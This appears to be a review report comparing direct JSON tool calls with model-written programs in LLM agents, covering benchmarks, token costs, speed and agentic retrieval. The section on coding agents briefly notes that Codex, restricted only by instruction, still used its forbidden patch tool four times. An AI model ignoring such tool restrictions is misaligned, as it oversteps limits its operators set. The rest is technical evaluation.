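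The paper's text favors code more than its tables do. It says that with code, all five Anthropic models and the three GPT-5.6 models match or exceed their JSON scores in all three smaller tests. But on chains, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.5 percent with JSON to 73.1 percent with code, a loss of eight entries. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.6-Terra also did worse with code, by one to three entries each. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 gained seven and eight entries, so the newest Anthropic models support the claim. The chain test has only 52 entries, so each is worth almost two points and the smaller differences mean little.

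Patel and colleagues also report that code's lead over JSON grows with the length of the chain, as expected if errors accumulate from call to call, and reaches 18.8 points for chains of 12 or more calls. The evidence is thin because only ten of the 52 chains have 13 or more calls, and the paper gives no table of scores by length. Code was faster for 13 of the 14 models, taking between 0.32 and 0.96 times as long as JSON. GPT-5 took 2.8 times as long with code because it wrote so much reasoning first.

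### Many calls at once

The fan-out test required 7 to 48 independent calls in one step, such as looking up the population of each country on a list. JSON agents could put all the calls in one message, so this test compares programs with batched calls. Ten of the 14 models scored 100 percent with both JSON and code, so most of the 13 models for which the paper says code matches or exceeds JSON were ties. GPT-5 gained the most from code, scoring 96.9 percent compared with 71.9 percent with JSON. Its JSON score began to drop once a task needed more than 13 calls.

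Patel and colleagues then gave Claude Sonnet 5 longer lists. With JSON, it made every call for lists of up to 70, but its score fell to 75 percent at 72 calls and to zero at 100. With code, it scored 100 percent at both lengths. GPT-5.6-Sol made all 100 calls in JSON, so the format itself doesn't impose this limit. A harness could work around it by splitting a long list into several messages.

Code used more tokens than JSON for short lists, because its instructions were longer, but fewer for lists of more than about 26 calls. Between 30 and 48 calls, each extra call added about 85 tokens to the JSON total and 9 to the code total.

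Another 16 entries asked for an answer based on the looked-up values, such as which three countries have the most people. Models often answered these from memory without calling any functions, so Patel and colleagues left them out of the accuracy figures.

### A crowded list of functions

In the last test, 31 entries appeared once with only the functions they needed and once with 128 functions, most of them irrelevant. The extra descriptions lowered JSON's mean from 83.6 to 81.3 percent and raised code's from 72.6 to 78.1. Patel and colleagues present this as evidence that code is robust. The result supports that claim, but JSON still had the higher mean with 128 functions, scoring higher than code in eight models, lower in four and the same in two.

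About nine-tenths of code's improvement came from the three models with the line-break problem. GPT-5.4-mini alone rose from 45.2 to 80.6 percent. For the other 11 models, code gained 0.6 points and JSON lost 2.6, which left the two methods practically level. Both changes are smaller than the 3.2 points that one entry is worth here, so they are weak evidence of a real effect.

Patel and colleagues suggest that the longer list helped weak models find the right function. Whatever the reason, GPT-5.4-mini's jump is evidence against the line-break problem being a fixed lack of ability. Both GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-4o also scored 100 percent with code in the fan-out test. In the paper's examples, the model puts its Python inside a shell command in the main test, but passes it directly to a tool in the chaining and fan-out tests. The extra layer of quoting may have confused some models. If so, a developer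 could avoid part of the problem by using a tool that takes Python directly.

A third arrangement, in which the model had to find the functions by searching through files, did much worse. Its mean score fell from 54.4 percent with only the relevant functions to 22.4 percent with 128, and every model declined. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.3 percent with only the relevant functions, better than it did with JSON or code, but dropped to 41.9 percent with 128. Patel and colleagues included this condition only as an internal reference and say it isn't an industry practice. However, it resembles Anthropic's 2025 proposal to present MCP functions as a folder of files, so the result is a reason to test such a folder with a large catalog before relying on it.

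### Functions that only echo

The main limit of all these tests is that each function only returns the arguments it received. If a model calls `calculate_triangle_area` with a base of 10 and a height of 5, it gets back the 10 and the 5, not the area of 25.

This matters most for chains. One task asks for the circumference of a circle of radius 7, and then for the perimeter of a square whose side equals that circumference. In the paper's example, the program calls the circumference function, ignores the reply and computes 2π × 7 itself:

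```python
f1 = geometry_circumference(radius=7)
circ = 2 * math.pi * 7
f2 = geometry_square_perimeter(side=circ)
```

It has to do this because `f1` contains only the radius. The test therefore measures whether a model can work out the intermediate values without the tools, and a program can do that arithmetic in code. This wouldn't work for a chain that starts by looking up an employee's ID, since no formula gives the ID. The fan-out example is even stranger, because its program ranks invented countries by a `population` field that an echoing function would never return.

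Patel and colleagues measured whether models write arguments correctly, and they acknowledge that results may differ when returned values affect later calls. Their experiment is good evidence that most current models can write a function call in Python about as well as in JSON, but it can't show how well a program handles data the model hasn't seen.

### When programs have to use the data

Two experiments from November 2026 fill this gap with simulated services that return records. *I-PTC* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces 240 tasks involving calendars, restaurants, deliveries, payments and similar services. The median task in the main group of 100 needs 51 calls. In one task, the agent must buy everything on a shopping list using gift cards at several stores while spending as little cash as possible. A script checks the final answer and, where relevant, the state of the simulated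 services, but not the steps the agent took.

The agents called the same functions either directly or from Python. An agent could run several Python programs, but each program kept no data from earlier ones. Mao and colleagues also gave some of the direct-call agents a Python interpreter for calculations, which couldn't call the functions. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three runs.

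| Model | Direct calls | Direct calls plus interpreter | Calls from programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18.6 | 17.6 | 71.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10.1 | 9.6 | 59.1 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 6.9 | 6.7 | 37.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9 | 51.7 | 82.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 10.8 | 39.4 | 71.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 61.8 | not tested | 84.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.0 | not tested | 83.9 |

These gains are far larger than any average gain on BFCL. Many direct-call agents stopped too early. GPT-5.4 averaged 31 calls per task when it called functions directly and 83 when it used programs.

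The interpreter gives the direct-call agent a calculator, which was expected to close part of the gap. It helped Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in this way, made no real difference to the GPT models, and hurt Gemini 3.1 Pro. An agent with a separate interpreter still has to request each record itself and copy it into its code. On long tasks like these, code seems to help mainly because the calls are made inside the program.

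The GPT figures probably exaggerate the difference for normal use. Mao and colleagues used an interface that didn't let GPT models reason before calling functions, and these models have three of the four lowest direct-call scores. Mao and colleagues also designed the tasks to require many calls and a lot of data, and revised any that proved trivial with every method. The results therefore show what code can do on long jobs, which a typical office assistant may rarely get.

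Looking at results between programs helped some models further. Mao and colleagues built a version that keeps variables from one program to the next, lets the model look up function descriptions as needed, and adds notes about past errors to those descriptions. It raised GPT-5.4's score from 71.5 to 80.0 percent but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 83.9 to 80.6. In tests on two smaller models, keeping the variables alone added between 0.6 and 5.7 points. These results give some support to the prediction that several short programs do better than one long one, although agents in the simpler version could also run more than one program.

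The second experiment, in Rai's *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026), is smaller, but Rai fixed the main comparisons in advance. Three open-weight models attempted 119 tasks with 42 simulated functions. The tasks come from only 21 templates, so they provide less evidence than 119 unrelated tasks would. The code agents got short hand-written hints about what each function returns, and Rai also tested them without the hints.

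| Model | JSON | Code with hints | Code without hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7 | 99.2 | 97.5 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6 | 89.1 | 66.4 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1 | 55.5 | 16.0 |

With hints, all three models solved more tasks using code than using JSON, although Gemma's gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Gemma and Nemotron did much worse with code than with JSON when the hints were removed. The hints serve the same purpose as the output schemas that OpenAI recommends, and Rai's result suggests that such descriptions raise some models' scores by more than 20 points. Other descriptions may help less, since Rai wrote the hints by hand and tuned them on similar tasks.

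Another difference is that the JSON agents got all 42 function descriptions at once, while the code agents searched for the ones they needed. Some of the code agents' lead could therefore come from their shorter prompt. The shorter prompt can't explain the effect of the hints, because both code conditions used the same search.

### Newer models or better ones

Patel and colleagues conclude that code hurts older generations of models and helps newer ones. The GPT-5.6 models fit this pattern, gaining 4.2 to 10.6 points in the main test, and so do GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

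GPT-5-nano wrote proper line breaks, but GPT-5.4-mini, which dates from March 2026, seven months later, didn't. Patel and colleagues suggest that a fix entered the training data between GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5, but GPT-5 is the older model.

Part of the newest OpenAI models' gain from switching to code comes from their lower JSON scores. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 72.2 percent with JSON and 82.8 percent with code, which is close to the 81.9 percent that GPT-4o scored with JSON almost two years earlier. The paper doesn't explain the decline in JSON scores. The newer models may format their arguments in ways that the scoring script rejects, but this is a guess.

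Whether a model does better with programs than with direct calls depends more on its ability than on its release date. Mao and colleagues tested eight models of different sizes from a single generation, Qwen3.5. The two smallest, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, did slightly worse with programs. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 32.2 percent with programs and 26.9 percent with direct calls, and the 27-billion-parameter model scored 79.4 and 62.6 percent. The largest model scored 75.3 percent with programs and 43.5 percent with direct calls. The gain doesn't rise steadily with size, but every model with at least 4 billion parameters benefited. Rai's results also fit this pattern, since the model that wrote the best programs hardly needed hints.

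Training can also help. Wang and colleagues trained two small models on ordinary conversations and about 7,000 recorded runs of agents using code. The one based on Mistral 7B solved 12.2 percent of the tasks in M3ToolEval, while the standard Mistral model they tested solved none. The one based on Llama 2 still solved none after training.

A model's recent release date is therefore weak evidence that it will do well with code. A developer who ran a few dozen scripts of realistic length through the actual tool would see a line-break problem immediately.

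### Agents that can already run code

*When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, July 2026) tests whether an agent that can write programs still needs other tools. It compares three versions of each of two programming assistants, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. One version had all the usual tools, including tools for editing files. Another had a command shell and tools for reading files. The third had only `execute_code`, which runs Python and shell commands and keeps its variables between calls.

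The experiments used 93 computation tasks, such as processing data or building a small machine-learning model, and 100 repairs to existing software from the SWE-bench benchmark. Each agent attempted each task three times with each set of tools. The table compares the code-only version with the cheaper of the other two.

| Work | Model | Change in pass rate (points) | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
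| Computation | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.00 | −24.6% |
| Computation | GPT-5.5 | +2.51 | −6.7% |
| Software repair | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.67 | +14.4% |
| Software repair | GPT-5.5 | +0.33 | −19.9% |

None of the changes in pass rate is statistically significant, and neither is the 6.7 percent cost saving or the 14.4 percent cost increase. With about 100 tasks in each group, a real difference of a few points could have gone undetected, but gaps as large as those in Mao and colleagues' experiment would have shown up.

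The two results are compatible. All of Yang and colleagues' agents could run code, so removing the editing tools only took away a convenience, whereas Mao and colleagues' direct-call agents couldn't put their calls in a loop. Small differences between sets of programming tools therefore don't show that JSON and code are equally good for fetching data.

The costs depended on how each agent used its tools. When Claude repaired software with code only, it had to write a script for every edit and produced 39.9 percent more output tokens. On the repairs that all three versions usually solved, its extra cost shrank to 4.1 percent, so most of the increase came from tasks where at least one version struggled. GPT-5.5 saved mainly on input. With its usual tools, the longest outputs reached about 40,000 characters, its shell's limit. With code only, the 99th percentile was under 17,000, because GPT-5.5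 often narrowed its searches or trimmed the text before printing it.

Codex had no setting to turn off its patch tool, so the restriction was only an instruction. In the 110 logs that Yang and colleagues checked, the code-only version used that tool four times, compared with 344 for the unrestricted version.

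## Measurements with working tools: cost, speed and task quality

A developer choosing between direct calls and programs also needs to know what each one costs and how long it takes, preferably from tests using functions that return usable data. Three sets of experiments from 2026 measured this. In all three, programs usually used fewer tokens, but the size of the reduction varied, as did whether the answers improved.

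Felendler and colleagues connected agents to ten of the 28 servers in MCP-Bench, a benchmark that uses working MCP services such as Wikipedia, Reddit, weather data and a unit converter. One agent called functions step by step. The other looked up the functions it needed and wrote one program for the whole task, then wrote another if the first failed. Each agent attempted 34 tasks: two for each single server, ten that needed two servers and four that needed three. The researchers ran both agents on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, and three judges based on GPT-4o graded the results. These models were at least nine months old when the study came out in February 2026, and OpenAI has replaced them several times since.

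Du, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HyperTool*, trained the open models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B to write blocks of code that call MCP functions. They also trained the same two models to make direct calls, using the same practice tasks and the same teacher model, GLM-5.1. This design avoids a problem with most comparisons of JSON and code, which test models whose makers may have trained them more on one format than the other. The trained models then attempted finance, software repository, maps and web search tasks from another benchmark, MCP-Universe. The code version averaged about 21 blocks per task, with two or three function calls in each, so it saw results far more often than Felendler and colleagues' agent, which usually wrote a single program.

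Rai recorded token use and running times as well as success rates in the test with 42 simulated functions, and added versions that help show where the savings come from.

### Tokens

All three models that Felendler and colleagues tested used fewer tokens when they wrote programs than when they called tools directly, and the difference grew when a task needed more servers. The study plots the difference without giving percentages. The direct-call agent kept every function description in its context window and ran independent calls one after another, while the program-writing agent loaded only the descriptions it needed and could batch calls. Writing code, loading fewer descriptions and batching calls could each have produced part of the reduction.

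Rai's experiment separates the first two. In some runs, a small model called a *router* read the task first and picked the functions the agent would see, on average 2.6 of the 42. The table shows the tokens used per task, including the router's.

| Model | Direct calls, all functions | Direct calls, short list | Code, agent searches for functions | Code, short list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26,602 | 15,099 | 4,362 | 5,703 |
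| Gemma-4-26B | 16,779 | 10,439 | 5,112 | 3,921 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 74,608 | 35,547 | 7,553 | 9,867 |

Without a router, code used 70 to 90 percent fewer tokens than direct calls. A short list of tools alone cut the tokens for direct calls by 38 to 52 percent, slightly more than half of what code saved. A developer could get that reduction without letting the model write programs. With the same short list, code still used 62 to 72 percent fewer tokens than direct calls.

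The results with the short list also suggest that shorter prompts weren't the only reason Rai's code agents did better. With equally short lists, Qwen solved 98 percent of the tasks using code and 82 percent using direct calls. Gemma solved 93 and 87 percent, and Nemotron 67 and 56 percent. The code agents could fall back on direct calls if they got stuck, which Nemotron did in 13 percent of its runs, so some of its gain may come from having a second chance.

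Direct tool calls use many more tokens as the list of functions grows. Rai gave Qwen ten tasks and padded the list with unrelated functions from a public catalog. Direct calls used about 16,000 tokens per task with 42 functions and 148,000 with 200. With 2,000 functions, the descriptions no longer fit in the context window and every task failed. Writing code used about 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 tokens per task at the same three sizes, and still solved nine of the ten tasks with 2,000 functions. Patel and colleagues' file-searching agents did badly with only 128 functions, but Rai's agents had a search function that returned ready-made function stubs. How an agent finds its functions may matter as much as whether it writes code, though ten tasks are too few to settle this.

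Du and colleagues found a much smaller saving. Their 8-billion-parameter model averaged 816,000 tokens per task with code and 955,000 with direct calls, a difference of 15 percent. Code cut the tokens by 78 percent on financial tasks, from 916,000 to 199,000, but raised them by 60 percent on web searches, from 861,000 to 1,379,000. Du and colleagues attribute the increase to deeper exploration, but the code version solved only nine of the 50 web tasks, one more than the direct version, and that difference could easily be luck.

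This is partly because the code agents made more function calls, 48 per task compared with 27 for the direct-call agents, though they took fewer turns (22 instead of 29). In Mao and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.4 also made far more calls when it called tools from programs. Each call costs less in a program, but the total cost falls only if the number of calls doesn't rise enough to cancel the saving.

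### Time

Felendler and colleagues found that agents calling tools directly often needed dozens of turns, while agents writing code usually needed one. Part of this gap comes from counting a whole program as one turn, however many functions it calls. Elapsed time is a better measure, and the code agents were also faster on average in their tests. But the code agents had more of the unusually slow runs, mainly when they had to search for functions across many servers before they could start writing.

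With code, Rai's median time per task fell from 4.9 to 3.6 seconds for Qwen and from 6.2 to 4.6 for Nemotron, but rose from 5.7 to 6.4 for Gemma. Rai also found slow runs. Gemma's mean time with code was 20.9 seconds because one run took 890 seconds and three others took more than a minute. When the router supplied a short list, the slowest tenth of Gemma's runs took at least 15 seconds, down from 25. This fits Felendler and colleagues' explanation, since the router takes over most of the searching. But the router also takes time, and Gemma's median rose to 8.1 seconds. Rai's simulated functions returned results instantly, so none of these times include waiting for a real service.

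Whether code is worthwhile for a model like Gemma depends on the value of a fast answer. Rai fixed a formula in advance that combines the three measurements:

U = success − 0.01 × (tokens ÷ 1,000) − 0.002 × seconds

At these rates, one percentage point of success is worth 1,000 tokens or five seconds. Code raised the average score from 0.58 to 0.94 for Qwen, from −0.40 to 0.46 for Nemotron and from 0.68 to 0.80 for Gemma, though Gemma's gain was small enough to be chance. If the penalty per second is ten times as large, Gemma scores lower with code than with direct calls, because of those few very slow runs. A developer could reduce the effect of such runs by stopping any program that runs for more than, say, a minute.

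### Quality of the results

Felendler and colleagues found little difference in quality. With one or two servers, code and the step-by-step agent had similar median grades for task completion, and code did slightly better on some single-server tasks. Code did worse on some of the three-server tasks, typically because it lacked a branch for a situation from which the step-by-step agent could recover. Only four tasks used three servers, so this last observation comes from a handful of runs.

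Code's good results are a little surprising, because GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were among the models whose scripts failed over line breaks in Patel and colleagues' tests. Felendler and colleagues' agents could rewrite a program after a crash, which probably fixed many such failures. A missing branch is harder to fix this way because it doesn't crash the program.

Du and colleagues found a clear improvement with code. Their published percentages correspond to the following numbers of solved tasks.

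| Area | Tasks | 8B, direct calls | 8B, code | 32B, direct calls | 32B, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 40 | 13 | 25 | 16 | 25 |
| Repository management | 28 | 2 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Location navigation | 35 | 9 | 10 | 7 | 12 |
| Web search | 50 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 11 |
| All | 153 | 32 | 51 | 37 | 54 |

Financial analysis accounts for 12 of the smaller model's 19 extra tasks and 9 of the larger model's 17. Gains in the other areas are small or appear for only one model.

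Even without training for code, the models solved about as many tasks with code as they did with direct calls after training. When Du and colleagues ran the untrained models with Wang and colleagues' CodeAct design, the 8B model solved 32 tasks and the 32B model solved 39. The choice of model also mattered. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 44 percent of the tasks with no special training, while the trained 32B model solved 35 percent with code.

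Code's lead on MCP-Universe was slightly larger when partly finished work earned credit. On the average score, which gives partial credit, code led by 13 points for the smaller model and 12 for the larger, compared with 12 and 11 points in fully solved tasks. If code's errors came in clusters, partial credit should have reduced its lead.

The rules probably favored code somewhat. Each run could use at most 50 tool calls, but the code version averaged almost 48 calls to the underlying functions. The limit must therefore have counted each block of code as one call, or it would have stopped many runs. A block could also run for up to ten hours, while a direct call was limited to two minutes. But most direct-call runs used far fewer than 50 calls, so the call limit is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

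Using code also changed why runs failed. Errors in running the calls fell from 22.5 to 8.2 percent of failures, and no runs failed because the model chose the wrong function. Answering too soon rose from 29.8 to 54.9 percent of failures. Du and colleagues suggest that a short, processed result can make the model overconfident, so it skips a second check. Mao and colleagues' direct-call agents often stopped before they had fetched everything. A loop can prevent this, but the model may still accept the program's output without checking it enough.

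### What the companies report

The largest reported savings come from companies describing their own products, and the most dramatic ones aren't measurements of completed tasks. Anthropic's reduction from 150,000 tokens to 2,000 is a worked example, for which it names no model and reports no test runs or success rate. Anthropic calls the change "a time and cost saving of 98.7%", but time and cost don't fall in proportion to input tokens, because caching makes tool descriptions cheap to reread and the model still has to write the program.

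Cloudflare, which runs network and hosting services, makes a similar claim for its Code Mode. Its interface for managing those services has more than 2,500 operations. Carey explained in *Code Mode* (February 2026) that Cloudflare replaced a separate function for each operation with two functions, `search` and `execute`, which both take JavaScript code. Describing these two functions takes about 1,000 tokens, while describing every operation separately would take 1.17 million, which gives the advertised reduction of 99.9 percent.

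Cloudflare got these figures by counting the tokens in two sets of descriptions, so they leave out the programs the model writes and the search results it reads. In Carey's example, an agent needs two searches and two further programs to check a website's protection against attacks that flood it with traffic. The baseline is also hypothetical, since 1.17 million tokens wouldn't fit in the context window of most models, and Cloudflare's earlier MCP servers each covered a single product. The closest thing to a test of the idea is Rai's padded catalog, where code used 95 percent fewer tokens with 200 functions. Savings on this scale are therefore possible when an agent would otherwise load a huge catalog.

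Anthropic has also published much more modest results from its own tests, some in its November 2025 announcement and others in its current documentation.

| Work | Tokens or cost with programmatic tool calling | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Complex research tasks | 37% fewer tokens (43,588 to 27,297) | Not given |
| Internal knowledge retrieval | Not given | 25.6% to 28.5% |
| A benchmark that Anthropic calls GIA | Not given | 46.5% to 51.2% |
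| Project management with 75 functions | About 38% fewer billed input tokens | No change |
| τ²-bench, simulated customer service | About 8% higher cost | No change |
| Customers' requests with 10 to 49 functions | Typically 20 to 40% fewer tokens | Not given |

Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks behind the two accuracy gains, which makes them hard to judge. On a test of 200 questions, for example, a gain of 2.9 points would be about six more correct answers. The figure for customers' requests may overstate what other developers would save, because those who switch the feature on probably have work that suits it.

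The same documentation says that calling ten functions directly uses roughly ten times as many tokens as calling them from a program. That would be a 90 percent reduction, more than twice what Anthropic measured on the project-management tasks. The gap is understandable, because a real task also includes instructions, reasoning and results the model needs to read, and using a program doesn't reduce the tokens those take up.

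All of these measurements come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Anthropic charges for the containers that run the programs. OpenAI doesn't charge extra for its containers, but an application written around a company's hosted runtime is harder to move to a competitor. Cloudflare promotes Code Mode together with the sandbox that runs it. Anthropic and OpenAI also sell tokens, so they earn less from a task that uses fewer of them, although customers may use agents more if they are cheaper. The τ²-bench result is easier to trust than the rest because it makes Anthropic's feature look worse.

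Token counts also exclude the work of keeping a sandbox secure. Felendler and colleagues found that running model-written code creates more ways for untrusted data to do harm.

### Matching the arrangement to the task

Felendler and colleagues examined their agents' runs and concluded that the pattern of calls explained most of the differences between the two arrangements. Both agents completed linear tasks, in which each call uses the previous result in a predictable way, but the code agent used less text. Code also did well on fan-outs, because a program can run the calls together and combine the results. Direct calls did better on adaptive tasks, where the agent has to judge what it finds before deciding what to do next, for example when picking out relevant discussions on Reddit.

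The results for individual servers are consistent with this. Code suited arithmetic, unit conversion and scientific computing, while step-by-step calls sometimes did better on Wikipedia and Reddit, where the agent had to read and summarize text. But each server had only two tasks of its own, and Felendler and colleagues proposed this explanation after seeing the results.

Later measurements support much of it. Du and colleagues' code agents gained most on financial tasks, which often involve fetching figures and calculating with them, and gained least per token on web searches. Anthropic's tests on τ²-bench are the clearest evidence against using code. Each conversation turn there needs only one or two calls in sequence, so a program has nothing to loop over and its overhead raises the cost.

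Felendler and colleagues also say that the shape of the task mattered more than the choice of model. Their evidence is thin, because all three models they tested came from OpenAI and were of a similar age. Other experiments found large differences between models. In Rai's, for example, Nemotron depended heavily on hints about what each function returns, while Qwen hardly needed them. The shape of a task is a useful guide only once a model can write working programs for the functions it has.

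Rai tested software that chooses the arrangement for each task, using a separate set of practice tasks. Every automatic chooser did worse for Qwen and Gemma than always using code with direct calls as a fallback. This seems to contradict Felendler and colleagues, who recommend choosing by task, but Rai's tasks gave a chooser little to gain. Rai kept only tasks that a reference program could solve, such as adding up invoices or following a chain of lookups, and none required the kind of judgment that gives direct calls their advantage.

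Letting the model choose between direct calls and code can also hurt its performance. When Du and colleagues gave the 8B model both options, it solved 27 percent of the tasks, compared with 33 percent with code alone. The code-only version could still work step by step, because a block could contain a single call, as 44 percent of its blocks did. A small model apparently does better with one format that covers both cases than with a choice of two. Stronger models may handle the choice better.

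OpenAI gives similar advice in its notes on GPT-5.6, where it recommends programs for "bounded, tool-heavy workflows" that need no new judgment between steps. According to its guide to programmatic tool calling, a program suits work in which code can filter, join, rank or total several results, or derive each call's arguments from the previous result. OpenAI advises a direct call for a single lookup, and also for the final check of citations unless the program keeps the original output and checks every item. If an agent can use both methods, the developer should assign each one to a particular stage of the work, because a general instruction to use programs efficiently doesn't specify where to switch.

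The guide contains no measurements of its own. It recommends starting with direct calls as a baseline and deciding what counts as a good enough answer before comparing costs. Otherwise, a program that prints too little can look efficient even though it leaves out the evidence for its answer.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's recommendations on search seem to conflict because they concern different parts of the job. OpenAI recommends direct calls for adaptive search, while Anthropic lists "agentic search and retrieval" among the jobs that suit programs best, and supports this with its own tests of filtering web results in code. A program can discard irrelevant text from 20 long web pages, while the model reads what is left and decides what to search for next. An agent that writes a short program for each round of searching can do both. Du and colleagues' agents worked in much this way, but they used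 more tokens on web searches with almost no benefit.

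## Retrieval experiments: prepared search against search steered by the model

Enhanced retrieval gives a model less agency than search it steers itself. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues, 2026) compares a system of each kind. The model that steered its own search had no other tools, so the results don't include the effect of having them.

### A fixed sequence and an agent

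The enhanced system handles each question in four steps.

1. A *router* decides whether the question needs a search at all. It finds the 20 most similar questions in a set of labeled examples, some suitable for the document collection and some not, and chooses the group with the higher average similarity.
2. A *rewriter* asks GPT-4o for a short passage that answers the question, and the system searches with this passage instead of the question. The passage may contain mistakes, but it usually resembles the documents more closely than a short question does.
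3. A *retriever* fetches the documents whose embeddings are closest to the passage's.
4. A *reranker*, a small model with about 300 million parameters, reorders the top 20.

The agent gets the question and chooses whether to answer or search. If the results look poor, it can reword its query and search again, but it has no reranker. Its prompt tells it to phrase queries as passages that answer the question, so it has less freedom over wording than "agentic" suggests.

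Ferrazzi and colleagues used four public datasets. FiQA has finance questions and 57,638 documents. CQADupStack-English has questions about English usage, and the system must search 40,221 forum posts for earlier ones on the same point. Natural Questions has questions on any subject and 2.7 million documents. FEVER has claims to check against 5.4 million Wikipedia documents.

The table shows the results for three of the four abilities they compared. Plain search means searching every time with the user's own words.

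| Ability | Dataset | Plain search | Enhanced | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to search (F1) | FiQA | 66.7 | 95.7 | 98.8 |
| | CQADupStack | 66.7 | 96.6 | 99.8 |
| | FEVER | 66.7 | 87.9 | 64.6 |
| Rewriting the query (NDCG@10) | FiQA | 45.3 | 43.5 | 43.2 |
| | CQADupStack | 45.8 | 42.8 | 44.3 |
| | Natural Questions | 43.7 | 43.9 | 51.7 |
| | FEVER | 66.2 | 81.1 | 83.1 |
| Refining the results (NDCG@10) | FiQA | 45.0 | 51.0 | 43.4 |
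| | CQADupStack | 46.0 | 48.0 | 44.4 |

F1 combines precision (the share of searches that were needed) with recall (the share of needed searches that took place). NDCG@10 measures how high the relevant documents rank in the first ten results. If a question has one relevant document, the score is 100 when that document comes first, 50 when third and 29 when tenth.

### Where each system won

The agent was slightly better at deciding whether to search when the collection had a clear subject, such as finance or English usage, and it needed no labeled examples. On FEVER it did worse than a system that always searches. Its recall was 49.3 percent, which means it didn't search for about half the claims it should have checked, even though it was told in its prompt that its knowledge might be out of date. Ferrazzi and colleagues blame needless searches, but those would lower precision, which works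 out at about 94 percent from their figures. The agent may have known many of the answers, since the claims concern Wikipedia facts, but a user who wants evidence from the documents wouldn't get it.

The agent also wrote better queries than the enhanced system, scoring 2.8 points higher on average. About 70 percent of that lead comes from Natural Questions. On the finance and forum data, the user's original wording worked better than either system's rewrite.

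The enhanced system was clearly better at refining the results. Its reranker raised the scores on both datasets, while the agent scored slightly below plain search. The agent searched again in only 10 percent of cases, and when it did, on average 53 percent of the documents it retrieved were the same as before. Ferrazzi and colleagues suggest giving agents a reranker, which seems sensible, but they didn't test it.

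In the fourth comparison, Ferrazzi and colleagues varied the language model, running both systems on four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Larger models improved the answers of both systems at about the same rate. The researchers used another language model to judge the answers. On the forum data, it agreed with human annotators 65 percent of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 72 percent of the time.

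The agent consistently used more tokens and time than the enhanced system, with about three times as many input tokens, nearly twice as many output tokens and about 1.5 times the running time. With Qwen3-32B on the finance questions, the enhanced system used 1,743 input tokens and 63 seconds per question, compared with 4,766 tokens and 94 seconds for the agent. The difference would have been larger if the agent had searched again more often.

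Rewriting took about half of the enhanced system's time, generating the answer took most of the rest, and reranking took at most 2 percent. Yet reranking alone added 4 points on FiQA and 1 on CQADupStack, and rewriting then added only 2 and 1 more. A developer with a limited budget should therefore try a reranker before a rewriter or an agent.

Stronger models may steer a search better. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 82.2 percent of questions about a collection of documents when it steered a keyword search, and 78.6 percent with Google's managed retrieval. The two arrangements also used different search engines, so steering may not explain the whole gap. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, was an exception and did very well with managed retrieval. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored lower when it had the further freedom to explore the documents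 with its own code than with a simple keyword search. Exploring with code used over 270 million input tokens and cost $850.

A system can also choose how much to search for each question. *Adaptive-RAG*, an earlier design, uses a trained router to choose between answering directly, searching once and searching repeatedly. According to *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026), a survey, the router picks a direct answer for 9 percent of questions (0.35 seconds each), one search for 53 percent (3.08 seconds) and repeated searches for 38 percent (27.18 seconds). The average is about 12 seconds, less than half the time of always searching repeatedly but about four times as long as always searching once. The router is only worthwhile if it reliably identifies the questions that need more than one search.

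### Keyword search, vector search and the harness

An agent that steers its own search can compare embeddings (vector search) or look for exact words and patterns (keyword search), which programmers often do with the `grep` command. Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in *Is Grep All You Need?*, using 116 questions about long chat histories from the LongMemEval benchmark. The answers are typically dates, counts or preferences that someone once mentioned.

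They ran five models in their own harness, Chronos, and in the model makers' command-line assistants. The harness either pasted search results into the conversation ("inline") or saved them to a file that the agent had to open or search. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4o judged correct.

| Model | Harness | Keyword, inline | Keyword, file | Vector, inline | Vector, file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
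| Claude Opus 4.6 | Chronos | 93.1 | 80.2 | 83.6 | 81.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 76.7 | 68.1 | 75.0 | 79.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Chronos | 83.6 | 83.6 | 76.7 | 81.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Code | 55.2 | 37.1 | 44.0 | 32.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | Chronos | 89.7 | 87.1 | 81.9 | 75.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 93.1 | 55.2 | 75.9 | 67.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Chronos | 91.4 | 79.3 | 82.8 | 76.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 81.9 | 81.0 | 75.0 | 82.8 |
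| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Chronos | 86.2 | 85.3 | 62.9 | 72.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini CLI | 87.1 | 68.1 | 67.2 | 74.1 |
| Mean | | 83.8 | 72.5 | 72.5 | 72.4 |

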